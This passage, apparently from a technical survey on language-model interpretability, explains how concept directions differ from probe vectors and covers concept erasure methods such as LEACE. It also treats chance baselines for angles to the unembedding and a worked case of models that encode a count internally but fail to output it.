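The closer the nuisance lies to the concept, the further the probe has to turn away from both. The angle θ between a and b is always 90° − φ, and the length of b grows with it. This follows from b·a = 1, because a dot product equals the two lengths times the cosine:

cos θ = 1/(‖a‖‖b‖).

A probe that responds correctly to the concept can come close to a right angle with the concept direction but never reach it, because an angle of exactly 90 degrees would need an infinitely long vector. The closer the angle is to 90 degrees, the longer the probe vector must be and the more it amplifies noise. If every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the probe's estimate has noise with standard deviation σ‖b‖. At φ = 1°, noise of 0.1 per coordinate becomes noise of 5.7 in the estimate, which would make a count between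 1 and 9 nearly unreadable.

Fitted probes avoid part of that drawback by letting some of the nuisance through. For φ = 10° and a nuisance with ten times the standard deviation of the noise, the linear discriminant lies 77° from a, close to the 80° that would cancel the nuisance completely. If the nuisance is only as strong as the noise, the angle is 9°. For φ = 1° and a nuisance ten times as strong as the noise, the angle is 59°, while complete cancellation would require 89°. A fitted probe at nearly 90° from the concept direction thus suggests strong nuisances that lie close to the concept. Too little fitting data can have the same effect, since estimation errors add length to the weight vector in directions unrelated to the concept.

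All this assumes that the probe reads the concept itself. If every long text also had a high count, a probe for length would predict the count well, but it could be exactly orthogonal to a. Checking whether the probe is orthogonal to the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, would not reveal this problem. The dot product of any probe vector with μ₁ − μ₀ is the gap between the two classes' mean probe scores, so it is zero only if both classes have the same mean score.

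The distinction also matters for angles to the output read-out, because only the concept direction's angle shows whether the concept is off-axis. With φ = 10°, the unembedding row u = (0, 1) is orthogonal to the concept direction, so changing z has no direct effect on that token's logit, yet the row's cosine with the probe vector is −0.98. If u = n instead, the row is exactly orthogonal to the probe vector, but the logit rises by 0.98 for every unit of z.

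### Many concepts in one stream

In a real residual stream, every concept is a potential nuisance for every other. Garg and colleagues describe this by applying the probe vector for concept i to a state that is a sum of many concept directions:

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

The estimate is accurate if bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and the remaining sum is close to 0. Each term of that sum, called interference, can raise or lower the estimate. If at most k concepts are active at once, with values between −1 and 1, the total interference stays below ε as long as every bᵢ·aⱼ is smaller than ε/k.

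So the probe vector for concept i must be orthogonal to the concept directions of all the others. The formula doesn't require two concept directions, or two probe vectors, to be orthogonal to each other. In Garg and colleagues' illustration, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not orthogonal, but the "cat" probe is orthogonal to the "happy" direction and the "happy" probe to the "cat" direction, so both readings are exact. To check whether a toxicity probe also picks up sentiment, a researcher should therefore take its dot product with the concept direction for sentiment. That dot product can be zero even when the cosine between the two concept directions is high.

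Garg and colleagues' Proposition 9, which proves that a concept direction can be almost orthogonal to its own probe vector, also lets all the concept directions point almost the same way. The construction begins with unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a\* and b\* that are all nearly orthogonal to one another, and sets

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*.

All concept directions share a large component λa\*, and all probe vectors share a large component λb\*. Because a\* and b\* are nearly orthogonal, these components contribute almost nothing when a probe reads a state. The remaining term, cᵢ·cⱼ, is 1 for a concept's own probe and close to 0 for any other.

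The cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is about 1/(1 + λ²), and the cosine between two concept directions is about λ²/(1 + λ²). With λ = 3 these are 0.1 and 0.9, or angles of 84 and 26 degrees. The width the construction requires still grows like k² log m, but with an extra factor of (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 for λ = 3.

Proposition 9 proves that such an arrangement can exist, but not that training produces it. Some evidence that the two vectors differ in trained models comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. For each feature, the encoder has a vector that detects it and the decoder has a vector that adds it back. Garg and colleagues note that these two vectors differ in practice and that researchers have been unsure which is the feature's "true" direction. On their account, there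 is no need to choose, because a feature has both a concept direction and a probe vector.

Proposition 11 limits how far the two can diverge. If no aᵢ or bᵢ is longer than γ and every reading is accurate to within ε, then

cos θ ≥ (1 − ε)/γ².

The proof uses the same arithmetic as the two-dimensional example. In a text where only concept i is active with value 1, the probe returns bᵢ·aᵢ, which must be at least 1 − ε, and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives the bound. If γ = 1 and the error shrinks to zero, each concept direction coincides with its probe vector and different concepts become orthogonal, so each concept can be identified with a single direction. But the bound loosens quickly. With γ = 2 and an error of 0.1, the angle between a concept direction and its probe vector can be as large as 77 degrees, and the proposition's separate limit on how closely two concept directions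 can align rules nothing out.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

A concept with K classes has K mean states. Their deviations from the overall mean, weighted by how common each class is, add up to zero, so at least one can be computed from the others. The differences between class means therefore span a space of at most K − 1 dimensions, called the concept subspace. Multiplying its vectors by Σ⁻¹ gives the probe subspace, which also has at most K − 1 dimensions. The two subspaces can differ for the same reason that a and w can.

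K means span at most K − 1 dimensions, and they may span fewer. The means for the seven days of the week could span six dimensions, but they span only two if they lie on a circle. The means for the counts from 1 to 9 could span eight, but they span only one if the state moves in a straight line as the count rises.

### Erasing a concept

Erasure methods remove a concept from a model's states so that a new probe can no longer detect it. Researchers use them to make classifiers fairer, by removing concepts such as gender, and to study what a model does without the concept. These methods also show most clearly why both the concept direction and the probe vector are necessary.

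In the two-dimensional example with φ = 10°, deleting the probe vector means removing the state's component along b, which leaves only the component along n. The probe then returns zero for every input, but changing the concept by one unit still moves the state by 0.98. A newly fitted probe can partly recover z, with the nuisance mixed in.

Iterative nullspace projection deals with this by repetition. It fits a linear classifier, deletes the classifier's weight directions from the states, fits another classifier to what is left, and continues until the classifiers perform at chance. *LEACE* (2023) reports a test on BERT, an older language model with 768-dimensional states, in which the concept was a word's part of speech, with 18 possible tags. After 20 rounds, the method had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

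Deleting the component along the concept direction a removes z in one step, leaving (0, t sin φ). It also shrinks the nuisance to 17% of its original size, and in a real model the "nuisance" may be something the model needs.

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, uses both vectors. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − (b·(h − μ))a,

where μ is the overall mean state, a is the difference of means, and b is Σ⁻¹a scaled so that b·a = 1. The method measures the concept with the probe vector and subtracts that amount along the concept direction. In the example, with the mean at zero, b·h is exactly z and the result is tn: the concept has gone and the nuisance is untouched. For more than two classes, the method first rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the subspace that correlates with the labels, and reverses the rescaling.

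Mathematicians call this an oblique projection, because it moves states along a line that is not perpendicular to the space where they end up. Earlier methods used perpendicular projections because these move each point the shortest distance. But erasure only determines which directions the projection must remove, so the space it projects onto can be chosen separately. *LEACE* proves that its choice has the smallest mean squared change of any linear map with a constant term that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that deleting the concept direction gives the same result when the states have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, in which case a and b point the same way.

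The guarantee rests on the theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean state. Equal means are sufficient because, for the usual convex losses, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every state were replaced by its class mean. When the class means are equal, that replacement makes all the inputs identical, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

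This protection has two gaps. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a non-linear classifier may still recover the concept, and even when the class means are equal, a linear score can rank one class above the other, which AUROC measures.

On the same part-of-speech task in BERT, LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags. In another test, it removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, and a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

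Another experiment compares LEACE with spectral attribute removal, which deletes the concept subspace without adjusting for correlations between coordinates. Erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. *LEACE* attributes the extra loss from spectral attribute removal to damage to other features, as the shrunken nuisance in the example would suggest. But spectral attribute removal also omits the constant term, so the correlations may not account for the whole difference.

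### One subspace for both jobs

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) divide the space of states into a concept subspace, with one dimension fewer than the concept has values, and the subspace perpendicular to it. Their goal is stricter than erasure because the concept subspace should ideally contain all the information about the concept and nothing else.

Correlations make it hard to test whether a division achieves this. In a language where the verb "walk" occurred only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, knowing which verb comes next would reveal its number. The perpendicular subspace would therefore contain information about number even if the division were perfect, and removing that information would require removing the verb's identity.

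Guerner and colleagues get around this by breaking the correlation. They combine the concept part of one text's state with the remaining part of another's and look at the words that the language model itself then predicts, without training a classifier. They score a division on four properties:

- *Erasure*: the perpendicular subspace has no information about the concept.
- *Encapsulation*: the concept subspace has all of it.
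- *Containment*: the concept subspace has no other information about the next word.
- *Stability*: the perpendicular subspace keeps all of that other information.

Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find one-dimensional subspaces for grammatical number in GPT-2 and Llama 2, grammatical gender in a French GPT-2, and opinions in restaurant reviews. On a scale where 1 is ideal, erasure averaged 0.64 and encapsulation 0.50. Number in Llama 2 scored somewhat better, with 0.76 for erasure, 0.55 for encapsulation, 0.78 for containment and 1.05 for stability (sampling error can push an estimate above 1). One direction held only about half of the information about number. They could not tell whether correlated features had led LEACE to the wrong subspace or whether the models encode part of the concept non-linearly.

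The two-dimensional example suggests another possible cause. A perpendicular division uses the same subspace to carry the concept and to read it. If that subspace is the line along a, the perpendicular line contains nothing about z, but the position along a mixes z with the nuisance. If the subspace is the line along b, the position along b gives z exactly, but the perpendicular line still contains a trace of z. A single line can both carry and read the concept only when the nuisance is orthogonal to the concept.

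## Measuring the angle between a concept and the output read-out

The cosine between a concept direction and the output read-out depends on how a researcher prepares the unembedding rows, which layer the concept direction comes from and which inner product defines the angle. Almost any two directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are close to perpendicular, so the cosine means little without a baseline for unrelated directions.

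### Preparing the rows and taking the cosine

The researcher starts with a concept direction a, such as a difference of means, rather than a probe's weights. The researcher then picks the tokens that could express the concept. For counts from 1 to 9, these are the nine digits, plus variants like "seven" if the model might use them.

The rest of the vocabulary still matters because other tokens can outscore the chosen ones. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) used the norm-scaled rows of the answer tokens as the output subspace. In gemma-4-26b, transferring the part of another prompt's state that lay in this subspace correctly shifted the digits' scores relative to one another in all 17 cases. But the model then output a non-digit token from its vocabulary of 262,000.

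The next step is to subtract the vocabulary mean, the average of the read-out's rows, from each row. Softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount, so adding the same vector to every row doesn't change the output probabilities. Suppose three tokens have rows (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1). The direction (1, 0) has a cosine of about 0.95 or more with each row, yet it raises all three logits equally. Subtracting the mean row, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), which are all orthogonal to (1, 0). It also raises the cosine between the direction (0, 1) and the first row from 0.32 to 1.

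If the question is which digit the model will choose, rather than whether it will choose one at all, the mean to subtract is the mean of the digit rows. Garcia reports that these rows have an average pairwise cosine of 0.735 in Qwen3-8B, so a direction can easily raise the logits of all nine digits together without favouring any of them.

The final normalisation also changes the angle. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates, rms(h), and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains can go into the rows instead:

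rₜ = g ⊙ (uₜ − ū),

where uₜ is the unembedding row for token t, ū is the mean row, g is the vector of gains and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. A gain of 4 on the first coordinate and 0.25 on the second turns the row (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the first axis, into (4, 0.25), which is less than 4 degrees from it. Some models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the state's coordinates. For those, the researcher subtracts from each rₜ the mean of its own coordinates.

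The cosine is then a·rₜ/(‖a‖‖rₜ‖). It ignores lengths, so a small cosine doesn't always mean a small effect. Suppose the row has length 1.5 and a state in 4,096 dimensions has length 200, so rms(h) is about 3.1. Suppose also that going from a count of 1 to a count of 9 moves the state by 60. At a cosine of 0.03, the token's logit rises by 0.03 × 1.5 × 60/3.1, or about 0.9, which more than doubles its odds against a token whose logit stays the same. The change in logits is therefore worth reporting next to the cosine.

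If a concept is represented by a subspace, *principal angles* replace the single angle. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. To compute them, the researcher builds two matrices, Q₁ and Q₂, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the respective subspaces. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles. The read-out subspace should be the span of a few chosen rows, because every concept would lie at zero degrees from the span of the whole vocabulary.

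### What unrelated directions give

To find the cosine expected by chance, fix one unit vector and rotate the axes until it lies along the first. Its cosine with a random unit vector is now just that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. In many dimensions the coordinate is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The average size of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives

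mean |cos| ≈ √(2/(πd)).

This is 0.029 at d = 768 and 0.0125 at d = 4,096, or angles of 88.4 and 89.3 degrees.

The baseline is higher if the researcher searches for the best match. The largest of N independent normal values is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. For 150,000 tokens that is 4.9 standard deviations, so at d = 4,096 the largest cosine would be about 0.076 by chance. This formula runs slightly high, and a finer approximation gives about 0.07. A cosine of 0.07 is therefore no more than chance would produce if the researcher scanned the vocabulary for the token closest to a concept direction, but it would be more than four standard deviations from zero if the token had been chosen in advance.

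| What the researcher compares | Cosine expected by chance | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction and one row, average size | √(2/(πd)) | 0.029 | 0.0125 |
| A direction and one row, exceeded 5% of the time | 1.96/√d | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| A direction and the span of nine rows | √(9/d) | 0.108 | 0.047 |
| A direction and the closest of N rows | √(2 ln N/d) | 0.168 (N = 50,257) | 0.076 (N = 150,000) |
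| Two ten-dimensional subspaces, mean over the principal angles | 0.85√(10/d) | 0.097 | 0.042 |

### Activations that fill few dimensions

These baselines assume that a concept direction could point anywhere. A model's states usually vary much more along some directions than others, and concept directions come from those states. The *participation ratio* counts how many dimensions the states effectively use. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix Σ, it is

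(λ₁ + … + λ_d)²/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

States that vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 50. For two directions drawn from the same states, the participation ratio replaces d in the formula for the mean cosine. With a ratio of 50, two unrelated concepts have a mean cosine of 0.11, about nine times the mean for 4,096 free dimensions.

Comparing a concept direction with an unembedding row is different because only the concept direction comes from the states. If r is the row scaled to length 1, the mean squared cosine is rᵀΣr divided by the sum of the eigenvalues. This is 1/d on average for a randomly oriented row, as before, but there is no reason to expect trained rows to be randomly oriented relative to the states. If a tenth of the row's squared length lies within the 50 directions, the average cosine is 0.036 instead of 0.0125. A row with no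 component in them is at exactly 90 degrees to every concept the states contain, so the angle gives no information about any particular concept.

The simplest way to get a covariance-matched baseline is to shuffle the labels and recompute the direction. The difference in means between two random groups of states varies most in the directions in which the states vary most. Ridge weights fitted to shuffled labels with a small penalty instead lean towards directions in which the states vary little. Each method of estimating the direction therefore needs its own shuffled baseline.

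For subspaces, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* draws one set of random controls from the whole stream and another from the span in which the mean state moves as the count changes. Controls that match only the number of dimensions are weaker, because equal rank does not mean equal covariance. Kumar and colleagues used this kind of control in their arithmetic study, comparing each pair of concepts with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same ranks. They counted an overlap when the smallest principal angle was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile of the random pairs. Some of the widespread overlap they found could therefore come from states that fill few dimensions.

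### Accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) asked in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* whether a language model's internal signal of how likely it is to be right shares directions with the confidence it states. They studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy by having each model answer every question 50 times, and asked for its confidence in a separate prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, ridge probes predicted accuracy with an R² of up to 0.55 and stated confidence with an R² of up to 0.85. The cosine between the two probe vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

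Two concepts can share other dimensions even when the single vectors representing them are orthogonal. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions per concept by fitting a ridge probe, removing its direction and repeating. The mean principal angle between the two concepts' subspaces was between 76.0 and 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer. Random ten-dimensional subspaces gave 79.1 ± 0.8 degrees.

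An angle of 79 degrees can arise by chance here because the states were first reduced to their 200 main components. In 200 dimensions, the last formula in the table gives a mean cosine of 0.19, which corresponds to 79 degrees. In a full stream of 4,096 dimensions, it would give 87.6 degrees, and against that baseline the same measurements would have looked like strong evidence of overlap.

Some of the angles are smaller than chance would suggest. The lowest mean, 76.0 degrees, falls outside the random range. The smallest of ten angles is naturally well below their mean, so it needs a separate baseline. For random subspaces of this size it would be about 67 degrees, but at layer 3 it is 56.8. A modest overlap at some layers fits these results better than Miao and Ungar's view that the angles rule out hidden shared structure. Their removal test also suggests some overlap. Deleting the accuracy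 subspace left the confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its R², while deleting the confidence subspace left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%.

They also computed concept directions for accuracy and confidence as differences of means. Unlike the probe vectors, these directions were not orthogonal. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between them reached +0.26 (75 degrees). When it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63 (129 degrees). The probe vectors came from different prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

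### Angles between logits and angles in the stream

Oskin's write angle is an angle between two vectors of logits. If R is the matrix of prepared rows, a vector x in the stream produces the logits Rx, and the dot product of two such logit vectors is

(Rx)·(Ry) = xᵀ(RᵀR)y.

The matrix RᵀR equals the vocabulary size times C, the covariance matrix of the rows. The angle between two logit vectors is therefore the angle between the corresponding vectors in the stream under a different inner product, which gives more weight to directions in which the rows differ more.

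The angle between two vectors in the stream can be very different from the angle between their logits. Suppose the variance of the rows is 100 times as large along the first axis as along the second. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles in the stream, but the cosine between their logits is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, an angle of 11 degrees. Conversely, the vectors (1, 10) and (−1, 10) are 11 degrees apart in the stream, but their logits are at right angles.

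The chance baseline changes too. For two random directions in the stream, the cosine between their logits has a standard deviation of about 1 divided by the square root of the participation ratio of C, a formula that doesn't include the number of tokens. For the concentrated unembeddings that Elhage and colleagues found in wide models, this baseline can be well above 1/√d.

### The causal inner product

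Park and colleagues looked for a principled choice of inner product, because training doesn't supply one. Their principle is that two concepts should be orthogonal if either can change without the other. "King" can become "queen" or "roi", so gender and language should be at right angles. To find an inner product with this property, they assume that learning whether a random word from the vocabulary is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. That assumption narrows the options to a family with d free scale factors. Setting them all to 1 gives the *causal inner product* of two directions x and y in the space of unembedding rows:

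⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y.

The matching inner product for two states is xᵀCy, the same one that gives the angle between logits. For a state direction a and a row r, the cosine becomes

a·r/(√(aᵀCa) √(rᵀC⁻¹r)).

The first factor in the denominator is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the changes that *a* makes to the logits. The cosine therefore compares the effect of *a* on one token's logit with its effect on all the logits. It is also unchanged by any invertible transformation of the rows and states that preserves the probabilities, so it removes the ordinary cosine's ambiguity between 80 and 88 degrees.

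To test the idea, Park and colleagues took 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, each defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", and averaged the differences between the paired words' read-out rows. Most of the resulting directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Related concepts, such as the ten about verb forms and the four about pairs of languages, formed visible blocks in the matrix of inner products.

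Critics object that the near-orthogonality would appear for almost any concepts. Using C⁻¹ is equivalent to *whitening* the rows, which makes them vary equally in every direction. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than the stream has dimensions, whitening could make all its rows exactly orthogonal. Any two categories of words with no members in common would then be orthogonal, however arbitrary the categories were. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, so exact orthogonality is impossible, but whitening still comes close. If the whitened rows have similar lengths, the root-mean-square cosine between two of them must be about 0.015, slightly less than for random directions. Experiments on Gemma-2B support the objection. Categories made of random objects looked as orthogonal as real ones, a matrix of random numbers in place of the trained unembedding gave the same pattern, and joy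 came out orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

The same objection applies to part of the other evidence. Park and colleagues found that adding the male-to-female direction to a state raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change that of "King" relative to "king". At the last layer, any change in the second comparison is proportional to the causal inner product between capitalisation and gender, so it would be near zero by default. The objection does not as easily explain their finding that, for 26 of the 27 concepts, the difference between the two words in a pair aligned with the average of the other pairs far better than differences between random words did. The causal inner product is still useful for making angles comparable, as long as the baseline includes made-up concepts whitened in the same way.

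### The direct path and the rest

Park and colleagues analyse only the state that the unembedding multiplies. Many other measurements compare a direction from an early or middle layer with the rows of the unembedding, as Garcia does for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. The cosine between them covers only the direct path to the output, so an early concept direction at 90 degrees to the unembedding may still affect the output through later layers.

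What a model writes to the residual stream at an earlier token, such as "cats", contributes directly only to its prediction of the word after "cats", not to its later answer.

One remedy is to measure the angle after the final block, where only the normalisation and the unembedding remain. *RepProbe* (2026), which tested whether video language models can count repeated actions, fitted a linear classifier at this point. The classifier predicted counts from 1 to 20 from the state at the last token of the prompt, and it was far more accurate than the model's own answers. A right angle measured here would rule out a route to the output through later layers for the current token. But it would not show whether later layers had already used a direction found earlier, at layer 10 for example.

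### A read-out for each layer

To measure angles at layer 10 fairly, a researcher needs rows that include the work of the layers above it. The tuned lens supplies an approximation:

logits ≈ W_U · Norm[(I + A)h + c],

where I + A is the layer's learned map and c its offset. The row for token t at that layer is (I + A)ᵀrₜ, and the cosine with a concept direction works as before.

In the three-dimensional toy model, including the extra block changes the row for "many" from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.2), which is 79 degrees from the count direction, (0, 0, 1). The difference between the rows for "many" and "few" becomes (0.2, −0.6, 0.04). At 86 degrees, this difference is still nearly perpendicular to the count direction, even though the count determined which word the model output.

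Results from tuned lenses suggest that the correction is large. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses on 226 million tokens for eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions where the tuned lens's top token matched the model's final choice rose from 20% to 35%, compared with about 1% for the logit lens. Over the middle layers, the tuned lens reached about 56% and the logit lens between 3 and 10%. The logit lens began to catch up only in the last fifth.

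A tuned lens is also a fitted probe, though. It learns to use any information that predicts the output, whether or not later layers use that information. It is also trained on ordinary text, where questions about counts are rare, so it may miss how later layers use a count when a prompt asks for it. A small angle to the tuned rows suggests that a concept predicts the output, and a large angle doesn't prove that later layers ignore the concept.

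Lombardo and colleagues also use the lens to follow a whole subspace through the network. They take the singular value decomposition of A and keep the k directions in the stream to which A responds most strongly, which they call the *predictive readout subspace*. They measure its similarity between neighbouring layers as the mean cosine of the principal angles. In all eight models the similarity rises, stays nearly level through a middle stretch that averages 59% of the layers, and falls near the end as the subspace turns towards the unembedding.

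This subspace is better suited to comparing layers than to testing one concept. It comes from A alone and omits the identity matrix I, which represents the direct path, so it contains the directions the lens corrects most rather than all the directions it reads. The similarity scores also need a baseline, because even random subspaces have a mean cosine of about 0.33 when they have 15% as many dimensions as the stream, and 0.64 when they have 50%.

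The *Jacobian lens* fits the problem more closely because it measures the effect of changing a state and doesn't train a predictor. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it to find concepts that a model is ready to output as words. The method calculates the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a tiny change to the state at one layer and position affects the final states at that position and all later ones. Averaging the Jacobian over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J per layer. The rows of W_U J are read-out vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary.

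Measuring a concept direction against these vectors accounts for later layers and for information that attention carries to later positions, so it works at the word "cats" as well as at the end of the prompt. As with the tuned lens, the final normalisation's gain should be multiplied into the rows first. On the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither was in the prompt or the answer.

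An effect on the output that appears only when a prompt asks for a count contributes little to an average over 1,000 ordinary texts, and effects with opposite signs cancel. For a claim about one task, it makes more sense to average the Jacobian over prompts for that task. The derivatives also describe only the effects of small changes. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's output is noisy and mostly uninterpretable, so a right angle there could be an artifact of the method.

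### What to report

A report of an angle should name both vectors, how the researcher estimated them, and the layer and token position. It should also state which inner product defines the angle, and whether the read-out rows are centred and include the gain. The baseline should apply the same estimator to shuffled labels. If the report gives the largest of many cosines, it should compare that value with the largest of an equal number of cosines computed from shuffled labels.

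The confidence interval should be for the signed cosine, because the absolute value can't fall below zero and noise alone makes it positive. It should come from resampling the prompts and estimating the direction again each time, with contrastive pairs and prompts that share a template kept together. A researcher can claim that two directions are nearly orthogonal only if the whole interval lies within a range around zero that they consider negligible. A wide interval that includes zero shows only that there is too little data.

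Noise also makes directions look more orthogonal than they are. If estimates from two halves of the data have a cosine of s with each other, each estimate's cosine with a fixed row is, on average, about √s times the true value. For Gemma-2-2B, where Henry's split-half cosine was 0.760, a true cosine of 0.10 would shrink to 0.087. With s = 0.1, it would shrink to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from chance at d = 4,096.

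A positive control guards against this and most other faults in the procedure. It applies the same steps to something the model does output, using the same layer and number of prompts. Garcia fitted a probe for the token the model was about to predict and found a cosine of 0.115, several times the count probe's. If the control had also been at chance level, the right angle for counts could have been an artifact of the method.

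## A worked case: models that encode a count but do not output it

Garcia's study of counting combines a layer sweep, a measurement of the angle between the count's direction and the read-out, a chance baseline, positive controls and several attempts at repair. It is the fullest case so far that a right angle between the two can stop a model from outputting an answer it has already computed, so each step is worth checking.

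In the introductory example, a passage mentions three cats, two dogs and three more cats, and the question is how many cats there are. The main test used counts from 1 to 9, with three runs of 200 test prompts each. Most measurements come from Qwen3-8B. Garcia repeated some of them on Qwen3-14B, Mistral-7B and two small Pythia models.

The ridge probes took as input either the average state over the item words or the state at the last token of the prompt. The best layer varied widely: layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, 3 of 24 in Pythia-410M, 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 39 of 40 in Qwen3-14B. R² was above 0.99 in the main models, compared with an average of −0.04 for 200 probes fitted to shuffled labels.

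Qwen3-8B's curve is almost flat, with an R² of 0.96 at layer 0 and above 0.99 from layer 2 onwards. Averaging by attention heads may explain this. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a passage outputs the average of the passage's value vectors. If the passage names each cat separately and passages are of similar length, the contribution of "cat" to that average grows in proportion to the count. A linear probe could then read the count from one such head's output, even if no step in the model specialises in counting. Shuffling the labels can't test this explanation, but probing a network with random weights could, because its heads also average. If the explanation is right, the probe at layer 2 may be reading a by-product of attention rather than an answer the model has computed.

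### The angle and its controls

At each layer of Qwen3-8B, Garcia computed the cosine between the ridge probe's weights and the unembedding rows for number tokens. The mean absolute cosine was 0.016, and no layer exceeded 0.032. Random directions gave 0.013 ± 0.011, and the alignment was no greater than chance in a permutation test (p = 0.79). At the last token, the cosine was at most 0.014.

Ridge weights are a filter, though, so their angle doesn't settle where the concept direction points. Garcia therefore compared four kinds of probe at layers 31 to 35:

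| Method | Mean size of cosine with number rows |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.011 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.016 |
| Difference of means | 0.038 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.040 |
| Random direction | 0.013 |

Garcia describes all four as near or below the random baseline, but the last two methods give about three times the baseline. The difference of means is also the method that estimates the concept direction. Its angle of about 88 degrees is still close to a right angle, and it could arise by chance if the states fill few dimensions. Computing differences of means from shuffled labels would show whether it does.

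Much smaller angles are possible. The predicted-token probe had a cosine of 0.115, and probes for the answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 with the output rows for A, B, C and D (angles of 61 to 72 degrees). Retraining the output rows lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 70.2% to 55.6%.

The angle is also close to 90 degrees when the model counts well, which is harder to reconcile with Garcia's explanation. On 540 prompts written in more natural forms, such as recipes, news items and conversations, Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% correctly. The cosine was 0.015, about the same as on the prompts where it failed. This suggests more directly that the angle does not determine whether the model can output the count, although Garcia concludes that the bottleneck extends to natural language. Later layers can carry the information to the digit rows, as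 the extra block did in the three-dimensional toy model.

The logit lens shows some of that transfer even on the harder prompts. When Garcia applied it at the last token and compared only the numbers from 1 to 20, the correct number ranked first in 41.6% of cases at layer 26 and 38.6% at the final layer. Some information about the count therefore reached the output rows by a route that the ridge probe's angle does not reflect.

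Garcia also argues that the problem gets worse with scale, because the cosine in Qwen3-14B was smaller than chance. It was 0.006 in one comparison and 0.011 in another, while chance for a stream of 5,120 dimensions is about 0.011. A random cosine would be 0.006 or smaller about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that the larger model is more misaligned.

### Retraining nine output rows

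If the digit rows point in the wrong direction, retraining them should improve the model's answers. Garcia retrained the nine rows for the tokens "1" to "9" (9 × 4,096 = 36,864 numbers) and left the rest of Qwen3-8B unchanged. For the scores below, only those nine tokens counted as possible answers.

| Task | Original rows | Retrained rows | Probe's estimate, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting items in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
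| Counting letters | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Length of a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Single-digit addition | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The unembedding scores each of the nine digits by taking a dot product with the final state, so retraining its digit rows is equivalent to fitting nine linear probes on that state and using their scores as the answer. The gains show that the count is still readable at the last layer and the last token, which a probe at layer 2 could not establish. They don't show that the original rows failed because of their angle to the layer-2 direction, since retraining would also improve rows that were poorly suited to the task for any other reason.

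In one control, assigning the trained rows to the wrong digits lowered accuracy, so the gain depends on matching each row to its digit. In a second control, changing nine random non-digit rows had no effect. When only digits count as answers, however, this change could not have affected accuracy, because the changed rows are left out of the comparison.

In another test, Garcia added 100 to the logit of whichever digit the layer-2 probe predicted. Accuracy rose to 98.7%, the same as the probe's. Adding that much forces the model to output the probe's prediction, so the result measures the probe's accuracy again and reveals little about the model.

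The retrained rows still fell 38 points short of the probe at counting items. Accuracy was 92% for a count of 1 and 100% for 2, but only 31% for 7 and 72% for 9. Garcia attributes the shortfall to competition from frequent tokens such as spaces and line breaks, but that can't explain it, because the score considers only the digit tokens.

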